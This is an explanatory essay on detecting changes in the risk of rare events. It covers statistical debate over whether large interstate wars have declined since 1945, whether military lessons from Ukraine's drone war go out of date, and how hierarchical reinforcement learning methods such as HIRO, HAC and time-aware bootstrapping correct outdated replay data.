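The longest-running argument about a change-point in rare events is about war. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Scholars call this period the long peace and disagree about whether the risk of large wars has fallen or the world has just been lucky.

In the mid-twentieth century, the English polymath Lewis Fry Richardson thought that new wars start at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, where the probability of a size falls as a fixed power of that size. A power law has a heavy tail, meaning extreme cases are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

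In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates heavy tails by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

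Clauset tested Richardson's model on 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called the deadliest quarter "large", which meant wars with at least 26,625 deaths. Five large wars began in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years on average, compared with one every 6.2 years before that.

To find out how unusual this was, he kept the start dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. The risk stayed constant in these simulated histories, yet 62% of them included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% included a period as violent as 1914–1939. Both periods could therefore have occurred without any change in the underlying risk.

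In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) extended the simulations into the future and estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner.

Much of the apparent decline in his counts also comes from including the exceptionally violent years 1914–1939 in the comparison period. At the rate of 1823–1939, the 64 years after 1940 would have had about ten large wars, but they had five. If the risk hadn't changed, five or fewer would happen only about 6% of the time. However, ten of the 19 large wars before 1940 began between 1914 and 1939. The 91 years before 1914 had the other nine, or about one every ten years. At that rate, the post-war period would have had about six, close to the actual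 five.

### Why one team found both 1965 and 1950

In January 2018, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort published a different analysis of the data Clauset had used. He included only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the range in which a power law fits well, and looked for the date that best divided them into two groups. That date was 7 February 1965, when an attack on a US base began what the database counts as the second phase of the Vietnam War.

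Wars in the earlier group had a geometric mean size of about 65,000 deaths, compared with 21,000 in the later group. In Hjort's fitted power laws, the chance that a war above the threshold would kill more than a million people in battle fell from about 11% to 1%.

Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. But that figure applies to a date chosen in advance, and he had picked the date where the difference was greatest. He also ran a running-sum test, related to the cumulative sum test, that accounts for searching for the date. The plain version didn't reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version tuned to this kind of change gave a p-value of 0.06.

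The published paper, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), modelled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and moved the most likely change-point to 1950, the year the Korean War began.

The two dates differ because the analyses measure different things. Hjort's earlier method describes how quickly sizes tail off among wars that passed 7,061 deaths. It discards smaller wars, so it misses the change if more wars stay below that number. The full distribution includes this change. The Korean and Vietnam wars were also enormous, and they probably carry more weight in a comparison of 51 large wars than in one of all 95.

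The change is also clearer in some parts of the distribution of war sizes than in others. In *The CAS Year*, Hjort (2022) finds a significant fall (p = 0.022) in the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed, but no significant change in the median.

Céline Cunen developed much of the method in her doctoral thesis. In *Wars and Whales* (2018), she explains that it assumes exactly one change-point, so it produces a date even if nothing has changed. She recommends also estimating the size of the change, which was significant for the upper quartile. She says the team should perhaps have started with a general test for any change, which is the kind Clauset used. She couldn't yet tell whether the two sides disagreed because of their models or their tests.

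The team was more confident in public. Cunen told Apollon, the university's research magazine, "We can already now say that the world has become a more peaceful place". In the same article, Hjort said that the break might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The two statements are compatible, because someone can be fairly sure that something changed without knowing when. But the case for a change then depends on the estimated difference between the two periods, and the date adds little to it.

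### More wars, more dates and deaths per head

*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) allows for more than one change. Its method divides the record into segments, measures how well a separate distribution fits each one, and adds a penalty for every extra division. Many standard detectors look for changes in the mean or variance, which a single world war can dominate. Fagan and colleagues instead compared whole distributions, with more emphasis on the largest wars, and first tested the method on simulated power-law data.

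Researchers using two databases that include civil wars as well as wars between states found that the pattern of war changed in the early to mid-nineteenth century, on either side of the world wars, and around the end of the Cold War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists their candidate dates as the 1830s, 1910, around 1950 and 1994. Breaks in 1910 and around 1950 would fit an exceptionally violent period that began and then ended, which is a weaker claim than a lasting move toward peace.

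Broader data also have problems. Fagan and colleagues give the example of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which by common estimates killed at least 20 million people. One of their databases lists only about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the rebellion's later, international phase, because the figures for the earlier phase are unknown. Researchers also have to decide whether to count Japan's invasion of China as part of the Second World War or as a separate war. Because there are so few very large wars, a few such decisions can affect the result.

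The economists Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel counted war deaths per head of world population and tested for a change in 1945 or 1950. According to Fagan and colleagues, they could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. The evidence was much stronger for 1950 than for 1945. Two of the largest wars on record, the second phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, began between those dates, so moving the break from 1945 to 1950 shifts both from the peaceful period to the violent one.

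Adjusting for population matters even more. A war that killed a million people would have killed about 100 of every 100,000 people alive in 1800, but only about 16 in 2000. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that wars grow in proportion to it, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. He adds that population has risen so much that the adjustment nearly always makes violence seem to decline.

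Deaths per head are still the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in a war, but they are a poor measure of whether governments have become less likely to fight large wars. A finding on one question doesn't settle the other.

| Analysis | Wars | Measure | Possible dates | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states | Deaths | Post-war period | Largest quarter | No detectable change |
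| Hjort, University of Oslo | 51 largest of these | Deaths | Any one date | Tail only | 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | Same 95 | Deaths | Any one date | Full distribution | 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | Between states, civil and others | Deaths, and deaths per head | Any number of dates | Full distribution, with extra weight on the tail | Several changes |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Between states and civil | Deaths per head | 1945 or 1950 | Wars above various sizes | Change in 1950 for some sizes |

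Clauset used the same wars and the same measure as Nygård's team, so their disagreement comes from asking different questions. Clauset asked whether an unchanged process could plausibly have produced the record, and found that it could. Nygård's team asked which single change would best describe the record, and whether that change was large. A moderate decline around 1950 would be consistent with both answers.

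### Wars since 2022

The war records in these studies end by 2007. Røsjø (2018) reported in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that the Oslo team's data ended in 2003 because no later conflict had met the definition of a war between states. The database counted the war in Syria as internal, despite the foreign armies involved.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 clearly meets the definition and has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers. The score from the cumulative sum test, this time without resets, gives a rough idea of how much the invasion weakens the evidence that large wars have become rarer. If the old rate is one large war every 6.2 years and the new rate is one every 12.8 years, each year adds 0.083 to the score and each large war subtracts 0.72, so a single large war cancels the gain from almost nine years of peace.

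Counting from 1940, the evidence favored the lower rate by about 5 to 1 in 2003. If Ukraine is the only large war between states to have begun since then, the ratio will rise to about 18 to 1 by the end of 2026 despite that war, because 23 more years will have passed. A second large war would reduce it to about 9 to 1. If the old rate is instead that of 1823–1913, the ratio is only about 1.5 to 1. All these figures overstate the case for a change, because the new rate is estimated from the same post-war years used to test it.

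The war in Ukraine therefore doesn't refute a decline in large wars, since they can become rarer without ending. It also provides little evidence about the risk of a much larger war, because the relevant events are wars on the scale of the world wars, and only two are on record.

### Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none

Suppose the rate of large wars halved in 1940, from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.4. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect this by 2003 only if four or fewer large wars had occurred since 1940. It would therefore have only a 41% chance of detecting the change, even if we knew the old rate exactly.

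Clauset acknowledges that his model can rule out only a dramatic change, and that it would take another century to tell whether there has been a smaller one, partly because there are so few large wars. But readers can easily take "no significant change" to mean "no change", and the difference matters for planning. Clauset's stationary model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years, but it assumes that the risk hasn't changed, so the figure doesn't show that the risk is still that high.

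A flat total can also hide changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that war may have become rarer among European powers while becoming more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the worldwide rate would be steady even though the regional rates were changing, and it would be a poor guide for governments in those regions.

### What knowledge of causes can add

We can't settle the question soon by counting events alone, so it makes sense to also ask why the risk might have changed.

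A learner sometimes knows the date of a change without running a test. The grocery retailer knows when the discount chain arrived, and a government knows when a new law took effect. Already having the date avoids searching through dozens of possible dates and finding one that looks striking by chance.

Known causes also affect how likely a change seems before anyone looks at the counts. Evidence that favors a change by 5 to 1 makes it about 83% likely for someone who thought the chances were even, but only about 33% likely for someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against. Clauset notes substantial evidence that democracy, alliances and trade reduce the risk of war, but adds that alliances can unravel, democracies can turn into autocracies, and closer economic ties can provoke nationalism.

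A third use is to find related events that happen more often. If the same cause affects events that are ten times as frequent, the delay formula gives a tenth of the delay. Civil wars are about three times as common as wars between states, so including them would roughly quadruple the number of events and cut the delay to about a quarter. But this works only if both kinds of war respond to the same causes, and Clauset left civil wars out because he thinks they don't.

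Hjort and his colleagues have tried combining battle deaths with other information. They found that democracy scores had little connection with the size of wars before the Korean War, but more democratic countries had smaller wars afterwards. They also used the frequency of the term "anti-war" in published texts. Such evidence accumulates faster than wars do, but people can write more about peace without becoming less likely to fight.

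Explanations that researchers find after dating a break are much weaker evidence. When the Oslo team estimated 1965, Røsjø reported that Hjort linked the date to television coverage of Vietnam and the peace movement, and that Nygård called it "a very plausible change-point". Two years later, the team's published paper put the most likely date at 1950, before most homes had a television. Almost any year in the twentieth century is close to some event that could explain a change. A proposed cause adds more to the evidence from the counts if researchers name it, and say what else it should affect, before they look for the break.

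## Does experience go out of date sooner for tactics than for strategy?

Many writers on war assume, as Clausewitz tended to, that tactical details go out of date quickly while strategic lessons last. Any test of this idea has to separate how fast a pattern changes from how often new cases arrive, because both affect how far back a decision-maker should look.

### Rare decisions call for a longer past

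In the earlier formula for steady drift, d is the change between one observation and the next. If a pattern drifts by d a day and comparable decisions come D days apart, it moves by dD between cases. The formula then becomes

best number of cases = (2s²/(d²D²))^(1/3)

and multiplying by D gives the time those cases cover:

best span in days = (2s²D/d²)^(1/3)

The table is a constructed example with s = 1. Its last column gives the typical error of the best estimate, where 1.0 means the estimate is about as unreliable as a single case.

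| Time between decisions | Drift per day | Best number of cases | Time covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.001 | 126 | 126 days | 0.11 |
| One month | 0.001 | 13 | 13 months | 0.34 |
| Two years | 0.001 | 1.6 | 3 years | 1.0 |
| Two years | 0.00001 | 33 | 67 years | 0.21 |

In the first three rows, the pattern drifts equally fast at every level. But someone who decides every two years should look back three years, while someone who decides daily should look back only four months. Strategists' use of older cases is therefore not evidence that strategic lessons last longer, since they may just lack newer cases. The older cases don't help much, because the best window of three years holds fewer than two cases.

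In the last row, the strategic pattern drifts a hundred times more slowly, and the best window grows to 33 cases over 67 years. Here strategic experience does last longer, but the strategist's typical error is still about twice that of the daily decision-maker. To use 126 cases, the strategist would need a pattern that drifted 730 times more slowly than the tactical one, and a record of about 250 years.

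So the answer depends on the drift rate at each level, which can't be calculated from the formula. The formula also treats results as equally noisy at every level. If strategic results were eight times as noisy, the best window would be four times as long and the typical error four times as large.

### Do strategic patterns change more slowly?

Some of what strategy depends on, such as geography, changes slowly. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union moved factories east, out of Germany's reach. In *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan reports a briefing that Russia is now doing the same on a smaller scale to escape Ukrainian strikes. Incentives can last too. Ryan argues that Russian leaders fear the return of veterans from a failed war because such veterans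 contributed to unrest after the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War and Afghanistan. If he is right, that incentive has persisted through the end of both tsarist and Soviet rule.

Institutions also delay the effect of new weapons on tactics. Salinas and LeVay (2026) note in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that early cannon and handguns reached European battlefields in the mid-fourteenth century. Firearms reshaped how armies fought only after states had spent centuries building formations that could use them well.

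Experience may also go out of date more slowly for strategy because a campaign combines many engagements, and a change that helps the attacker in one may hurt the attacker in another. If a campaign's result is the average of k engagements, and the pattern in each drifts by d in its own random direction, the average drifts by only about d/√k. With 100 engagements, the campaign-level pattern drifts a tenth as fast. A campaign would need 10,000 engagements for this effect to produce the hundredfold difference in the table.

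But the changes cancel only if they are independent. A cheap drone that works in every engagement changes them all in the same direction, so the average changes as fast as the individual engagements do. Even a very general assumption can fail this way. For decades, Western armies planned on the assumption that control of the air would let their ground forces move freely. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), by Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, argues that this no longer holds, because an air force can dominate the higher altitudes and still be unable to stop thousands of small drones flying just above the ground. Strategic plans also depend on what the levels below can do, so a tactical change can undermine them.

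Strategic lessons may also appear durable because nobody has enough cases to refute them. By the delay formula in the previous section, if an event happens every two years on average, an observer needs about 39 years to be reasonably sure that its rate has halved. A strategist could therefore apply an outdated lesson for an entire career without seeing clear evidence against it.

### The cost of abstraction

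A lesson can also last because it predicts very little. Commanders in 1944 could follow the maxim "concentrate force at the decisive point" by massing tanks. In Ukraine, according to Zagorodnyuk, troops who try to mass usually take losses before they meet enemy ground forces. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that attackers now have to spread out, come together quickly to take an objective, and spread out again.

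The maxim is compatible with both ways of fighting because it doesn't specify what to concentrate, where, or for how long. A more specific rule, such as "assemble your armoured vehicles a few kilometres behind the front before attacking", has gone out of date, but unlike the maxim, it is specific enough for a commander to act on.

A simple calculation shows what the maxim's durability costs. Suppose a specific rule picks the winner of a battle 80% of the time in the regime it came from, and 50% of the time, no better than a coin, in any other. A maxim picks the winner 55% of the time in every regime. If p is the probability that the old regime still holds, the specific rule is better on average when

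0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.55

which is true whenever p is above about 17%. A rule that has probably expired can therefore be a better bet than one that never will. The balance shifts if the expired rule is actively misleading. If it picks the winner only 30% of the time in a new regime, p has to be above 50%.

Principles of command raise the same problem. Bolton and Nagl (2026), in *Innovation and Adaptation*, conclude that each year of the war in Ukraine has reinforced the principles of "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. They contrast Ukraine's use of these principles with Russia's centralised command. Yet by their account, Russia won the battle of Avdiivka in early 2024 by massing far more troops and accepting far higher casualties. Mission command may still have been the better approach, since Ukraine might have lost more without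 it, but anyone who used it to predict the winner at Avdiivka would have been wrong.

### How quickly tactics change in Ukraine

In the summer of 2025, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the US research organisation CNA, estimated that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The journalist David Axe reported this estimate for CEPA, a think tank, and described one such cycle. In October 2025, Russian units began driving armoured vehicles forward under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November, they broke into the defences around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then put thermal cameras on many of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month.

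That cycle took about three months, but others are shorter. Ukrainians told Ryan that a technique for getting long-range drones past Russian air defences could be out of date within a week or two. Responses also build on each other, as Ryan describes in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Both armies jammed the radio links of enemy drones, so drone makers replaced the radio links with fibre-optic cables. Ukraine developed cheap interceptor drones to bring these drones down. Russian crews then began flying their drones higher, painting them to be harder to spot, and dodging the interceptors.

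Bendett's range is an expert's impression, not a count of actual cycles. A countermeasure also rarely makes a weapon worthless. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered drones escaped interception at the start of summer 2026, but a few months later Ukraine was intercepting 77% of them. The share that escaped had fallen by about half, so a Russian planner using the earlier figure would have been too optimistic but not completely wrong.

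At this speed, making decisions often helps a great deal. A crew that flies five missions a day completes 70 in two weeks and 450 in three months, so it can learn how a new regime works before that regime ends. Someone planning an offensive can't, because the regime may change many times before the offensive is over. Russia's push toward Pokrovsk lasted almost two years, long enough for 7 to 48 of Bendett's cycles.

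### Have the results changed too?

In an August 2023 article for Military Times, Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, argued that the fighting in Ukraine was producing mostly familiar results, even though some of the tools were new. Armies respond to deadlier weapons by spreading out, taking cover and hiding, which makes the weapons much less effective.

Biddle used tank losses as one example. In the first year and a half of the war in Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they had started with. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943, counting tanks built during the year, and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people concluded from those earlier losses that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also estimated that Ukraine caused about eight Russian casualties for every hundred artillery rounds, compared with three in the Second World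 War and two in the First, which he saw as the continuation of a steady trend.

The tank comparison is good evidence that heavy losses alone don't make a weapon obsolete. The artillery comparison is weaker because eight is almost three times the figure for the Second World War, the estimate relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties, and the trend line is based on only three wars.

The main cause of casualties has also changed since he wrote. In 2023, some analysts attributed 80–90% of casualties to artillery. By June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* attributed 75–85% of casualties near the front to drones. A Ukrainian defence source told Burke (2026, *August in Ukraine*) that drones caused 97.8% of Russian casualties. Ryan warns that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.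 But even if the figures were much too high, drones would still be the main cause of casualties.

Drones have also changed how soldiers move. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide in which drones can spot and attack almost anything that moves. A Ukrainian officer said one group would take four hours to walk a kilometre, because the soldiers had to hide whenever they heard a drone. Ryan found that vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. In many places, Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, and they mainly act as spotters for drone crews further back. Russia attacks with teams of two to four, and sometimes with one soldier under a thermal blanket.

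Both sides can cite these facts. Biddle said armies would spread out and hide, although few have ever done so to this degree. Zagorodnyuk counts the same behaviour as part of a revolution, which he defines as a change that makes established ways of fighting unreliable. He accepts that armies still need older weapons, so two common replies to talk of a drone revolution don't count against his version. One is that Ukrainian brigades still have three to five infantry battalions alongside one or two drone battalions, as Ryan reports. The other is that a modern tank can survive 10 to 20 hits from small drones, as some experts told Burke.

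### How fast armies advance

The speed of an advance is a more direct measure of results. CSIS has calculated it for several offensives in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (2026) and the earlier *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*. Defence Matters, a European news site, reports CSIS's figures for Ukraine's attacks.

| Offensive | Attacker | Dates | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somme | Britain and France | 1916 | 80 |
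| Kharkiv | Ukraine | September 2022 | 7,400 |
| Kherson | Ukraine | August–November 2022 | 590 |
| Robotyne | Ukraine | June–August 2023 | 90 |
| Chasiv Yar | Russia | February 2024–January 2026 | 15 |
| Pokrovsk | Russia | February 2024–January 2026 | 70 |
| Kupiansk | Russia | November 2024–January 2026 | 23 |
| Huliaipole | Russia | November 2025–January 2026 | 297 |

The offensives at Robotyne and Pokrovsk are the best support for Biddle's argument. Ukraine attacked through minefields and layered fortifications at Robotyne when artillery still caused most casualties. Russia attacked toward Pokrovsk when drones were replacing artillery as the main cause of casualties. The weapons had changed a great deal, but the two offensives advanced at nearly the same speed, and both speeds were close to that of the Somme offensive.

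Because of this similarity, a government estimating how long an offensive might take could learn from the Somme to expect months or years. A commander who has to cross the ground learns much less from it. Attackers needed engineers to clear mines at Robotyne, while at Pokrovsk they needed ways to hide from drones or jam them.

The table also shows that experience of whole campaigns can mislead people within a year. The attack at Robotyne began nine months after the one at Kharkiv and moved about 80 times more slowly. A planner who took Kharkiv as the precedent would have badly overestimated its speed, though Kharkiv was among the most recent cases available. The main change was in the situation, because Russia had had time to prepare its defences. Attacks on fortified lines were a better reference class, and an older one would have been a better guide than Kharkiv.

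Salinas and LeVay offer another explanation for the slow pace. They think drones dominate in Ukraine because Russia is bad at combining infantry, armour and air power, and that a more capable army would drive the drone crews from their positions. They say they have changed their minds since 2025, when they held a bolder view of drones. Ukraine's surprise attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 gives them some support, since mechanised forces broke through despite the drones, although Ukraine couldn't hold the ground. But Burke cites a report that a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out a US armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany. An exercise is only a rough substitute for combat, but the brigade belonged to the kind of army that Salinas and LeVay expect to do better.

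The evidence from 2026 is the most serious challenge to Biddle because it concerns results. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that Russia took 30 square kilometres in June 2026, compared with 481 in June 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *ISW*, 2026). In October, Russia lost more ground than it took for the second month in a row, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres that month. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes much of the slowdown to drones that hit supply routes and radar 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front.

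These changes matter to both armies, but they are small compared with the roughly 115,000 square kilometres Russia seized in the first five weeks of the invasion. A shift from slow gains to almost none still leaves a static front, as we would expect from Biddle's argument. Only a drone-led breakthrough, or a long run of them, would show that the results had changed as much as the tools.

At the highest level, Ledwidge (2026), a lecturer in military strategy at the University of Portsmouth, compares the war in Ukraine to the First World War because both became contests of endurance. He expects manpower above all to decide the outcome, along with industry, economic resilience and political will. In 1918, German stormtroopers broke through with new infiltration tactics, but the British and French adapted, and the arrival of American troops shifted the balance. Unlike "concentrate force", this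 lesson could turn out to be wrong. If Ukraine kept pushing back a much larger country while short of soldiers, manpower would look less decisive than Ledwidge thinks. Russia's setbacks in 2026 are slight evidence of that, but the war isn't over, and it will add only one case to a record in which comparable wars are decades apart.

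## Why does a planner's experience go out of date when the level below it changes?

A plan's chance of success can change because the people carrying it out have changed, even if the enemy and the terrain haven't. A general who once learned that his troops couldn't cross a river at night may still avoid night crossings after they have learned how. The same problem arises inside some of the systems that AI researchers train, so they can measure the harm such outdated lessons do, which historians rarely can.

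Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a system into levels. An upper level sets a subgoal, such as reaching a certain spot, and a lower level chooses the individual movements. After a set number of movements, such as ten, the upper level sets another subgoal. Each level learns its own policy, usually at the same time as the other. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, compare the two levels to a manager and a worker whose shared vocabulary keeps changing its meaning.

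Trial and error is slow, so many systems store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. A typical upper-level record contains the starting situation, the subgoal, the reward and the situation that followed.

### How an accurate record becomes misleading

Suppose a robot can reach its target through a door, which earns 10 points, or along a slow corridor, which always earns 4. The upper level has chosen "go through the door" 20 times, and the robot has failed every time because the lower level couldn't open doors. The lower level then learns to turn handles while pursuing other subgoals, and would now get through the door 90% of the time. The door route is now worth 9 points on average, but its average in the replay buffer is still 0.

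If the upper level averages its records, it needs about 17 new attempts before the door looks better than the corridor, and until then it has little reason to try the door. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a similar "vicious cycle" in systems that learn where each skill works. A skill fails somewhere, so the system stops using it there, and the skill never gets the practice it needs. One solution is to give the system a bonus for retrying skills where they are most likely to improve.

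In this example, the lower level has changed. It is part of the upper level's environment, so the probability of success given the subgoal, P(Y | X), has changed too. The outside world hasn't changed, and no opponent is involved. The probabilities for single movements haven't changed either. For instance, turning the handle always opened the door.

If someone had changed the lock, the records of single movements would be out of date too. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) addresses this by prioritizing the old records that the change affected least. On four simulated tasks, this improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods.

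The simplest way to keep the upper level's experience valid is to train the lower level first and then freeze it. But a frozen lower level can't learn new skills a later part of the task may require. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) still lists the changing lower level as a core challenge when both levels learn together.

### HIRO: finding a subgoal that fits the old actions

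Two early remedies, developed independently in 2017 and 2018, rewrite the old records. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, which keeps the recorded actions but changes the subgoal attached to them. For each old record, HIRO looks for the subgoal that would make the current lower level act most like the old one did:

1. Take ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change in position that the robot actually achieved, and eight random variations on that change.
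2. For each candidate, calculate what the current lower level would do in each recorded situation.
3. Choose the candidate with the smallest total squared difference between those actions and the recorded ones.

Suppose the old lower level was told to "go through the door", but walked up to the door and pushed against it until time ran out. Given the same subgoal, the current lower level would turn the handle, so the recorded actions now fit the subgoal "stand against the door" better. HIRO therefore replaces the old subgoal in the record with that one. The record then shows that standing against the door earned nothing, which is still true with the current lower level.

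Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, using ten training runs of 10 million steps per task. The best learned policies succeeded 99% of the time in a maze and 92% of the time in Ant Push, where the ant must push a block out of its way. They succeeded 66% of the time in Ant Fall, where the ant must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. The competing methods' best results were 56% in Ant Push and 7% in Ant Fall.

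Nachum and colleagues also trained the system without relabelling, to see how much the outdated records mattered. The system often did quite well, but relabelling helped significantly in Ant Push and Ant Fall. In another test, they trained the lower level for 2 million steps and then froze it. This version did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks but better on a simpler task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs. They took this as a sign that their correction was still imperfect.

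One weakness of HIRO is that it compares actions in the situations the old lower level encountered. The current lower level might act differently at the first step and never reach the later situations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* that the resulting errors accumulate over the length of a subgoal. They address this by training a model of the environment and using it to simulate where the current lower level would have gone.

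Wang and colleagues also found that relabelling can produce subgoals unlike any the upper level has set, which makes training unstable. They therefore move each old subgoal only part of the way toward its replacement. The size of the move needs careful tuning, because a small move corrects too little and a large one brings back the instability. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, still uses HIRO-style relabelling.

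### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: recording what was achieved

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other early remedy, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). HAC replaces the subgoal with the state the robot reached. If the upper level chose "go through the door" and the robot ended up beside the door, HAC records the subgoal as "go to the spot beside the door" and treats it as a success. The upper level therefore learns as if the lower level could already reach any subgoal it is given.

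This requires a reward that doesn't depend on the route, since nobody knows what route a perfect lower level would have taken. HAC gives the upper level a reward of −1 for each subgoal that doesn't bring the robot to its final goal, and 0 for one that does.

A system trained only on these records would never learn that some subgoals are too far away. HAC therefore tests a fraction of its subgoals by having the lower level pursue them without random exploration. If the lower level fails, the upper level receives a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed, such as −5 for five steps.

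These penalties can also go out of date, because they depend on what the lower level could do at the time. Levy and colleagues expect them to matter little for reachable subgoals, since the relabelled records should greatly outnumber them. But in the door example, the robot has never reached the far side, so penalties are its only direct evidence about going there.

Levy and colleagues compared systems with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and simulated robots, with 50 runs for each grid task and at least seven for each robot task. Three levels beat two, and two beat one, on every task. HAC also clearly beat HIRO on three robot tasks. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's upper level may not be able to learn much until the lower level settles, because HIRO values subgoals by what the current lower level can do. But HAC also relabels final goals, which creates examples of success when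 rewards are rare. HIRO doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much of HAC's advantage came from the different treatment of old subgoals.

Gürtler and colleagues proved that, leaving aside the test penalties, HAC's relabelling gives the upper level stationary data if each subgoal describes the complete state of the world. In practice, a subgoal often describes only the robot, while other things in the world may be moving too. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds to reach a ledge, and a moving platform arrives there at the same time. If the lower level improves and the robot gets there in 12 seconds, the platform hasn't arrived and the plan fails. Relabelling doesn't help, because the old and new records have the same subgoal but different outcomes.

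Their own method has the upper level specify both a subgoal and when to reach it. It learned three new tasks with moving elements on which earlier methods failed to find stable solutions. The method's proof assumes that the robot doesn't affect the moving parts of the world, but the researchers argue that it can also work when such effects are rare, as when a racket briefly hits a ball.

### Time-aware bootstrapping: revaluing the original subgoal

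In October 2026, Liu and Jing objected to both early remedies in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*. HAC can't handle rewards that depend on the route. Two routes to the same place may earn 1 point and 10 points, and replacing the subgoal with the endpoint doesn't make them equivalent. HIRO can handle such rewards, but its corrected record is about a different subgoal. In the door example, the upper level learns that standing against the door earns nothing, but it gets no new estimate for going through the door. When Liu and Jing examined models trained with a version of HIRO's relabelling, only 27.9% of the relabelled examples had kept their original subgoal.

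Their method, hierarchical time-aware bootstrapping (HTB), estimates what the original subgoal would be worth now. It relies on the fact that the effects of single movements haven't changed. If s is the current state, g the subgoal and t the number of steps before the upper level chooses again, the value of the subgoal is

V_t(s, g) = expected value of [r + V_(t−1)(s′, g)]

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and the current lower level chooses the movement. On the last step, the second term becomes the discounted value of the next subgoal.

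Suppose one old record shows that turning the handle opens the door, and another shows that walking through an open door earns 10 points. The robot is at the closed door with two steps left before the next decision, and the current lower level would turn the handle and then walk through. HTB can combine the two records and value "go through the door" at 10 points, even if the robot has never completed that subgoal. With only one step left, the robot could open the door but not get through, so the subgoal would earn nothing in that time. HTB therefore has to track the time remaining.

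The old records have to cover the movements the current lower level would make. If the robot has never turned a handle, the system has no data on what would happen if it did. The recorded state also has to include everything that affects the outcome. The Push and Fall tests don't strictly meet this condition, because the observations leave out the movable block's position.

HTB combines this update with relabelled records, which get 95% of the weight in the main tests. On Ant Fall, it succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's version of HIRO. The 95% interval for the difference was 9 to 39 percentage points, based on five training runs per method. On Ant Push, the success rates were 14% and 0%, but the interval for the difference included zero.

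The original HIRO paper reported 66% and 92% on these tasks, far above either method here. Liu and Jing didn't reproduce the original training setup exactly, and they measured success at the end of training instead of using the best learned policy. Their results are evidence that HTB improves on HIRO in their setup, but not that it would beat the original.

Their other tests help separate the effects of relabelling and the new update. The table below shows success rates for four versions, all of which keep track of the remaining time. The last row is for a separate task, Reacher, in which the system earns a reward only for reaching the goal.

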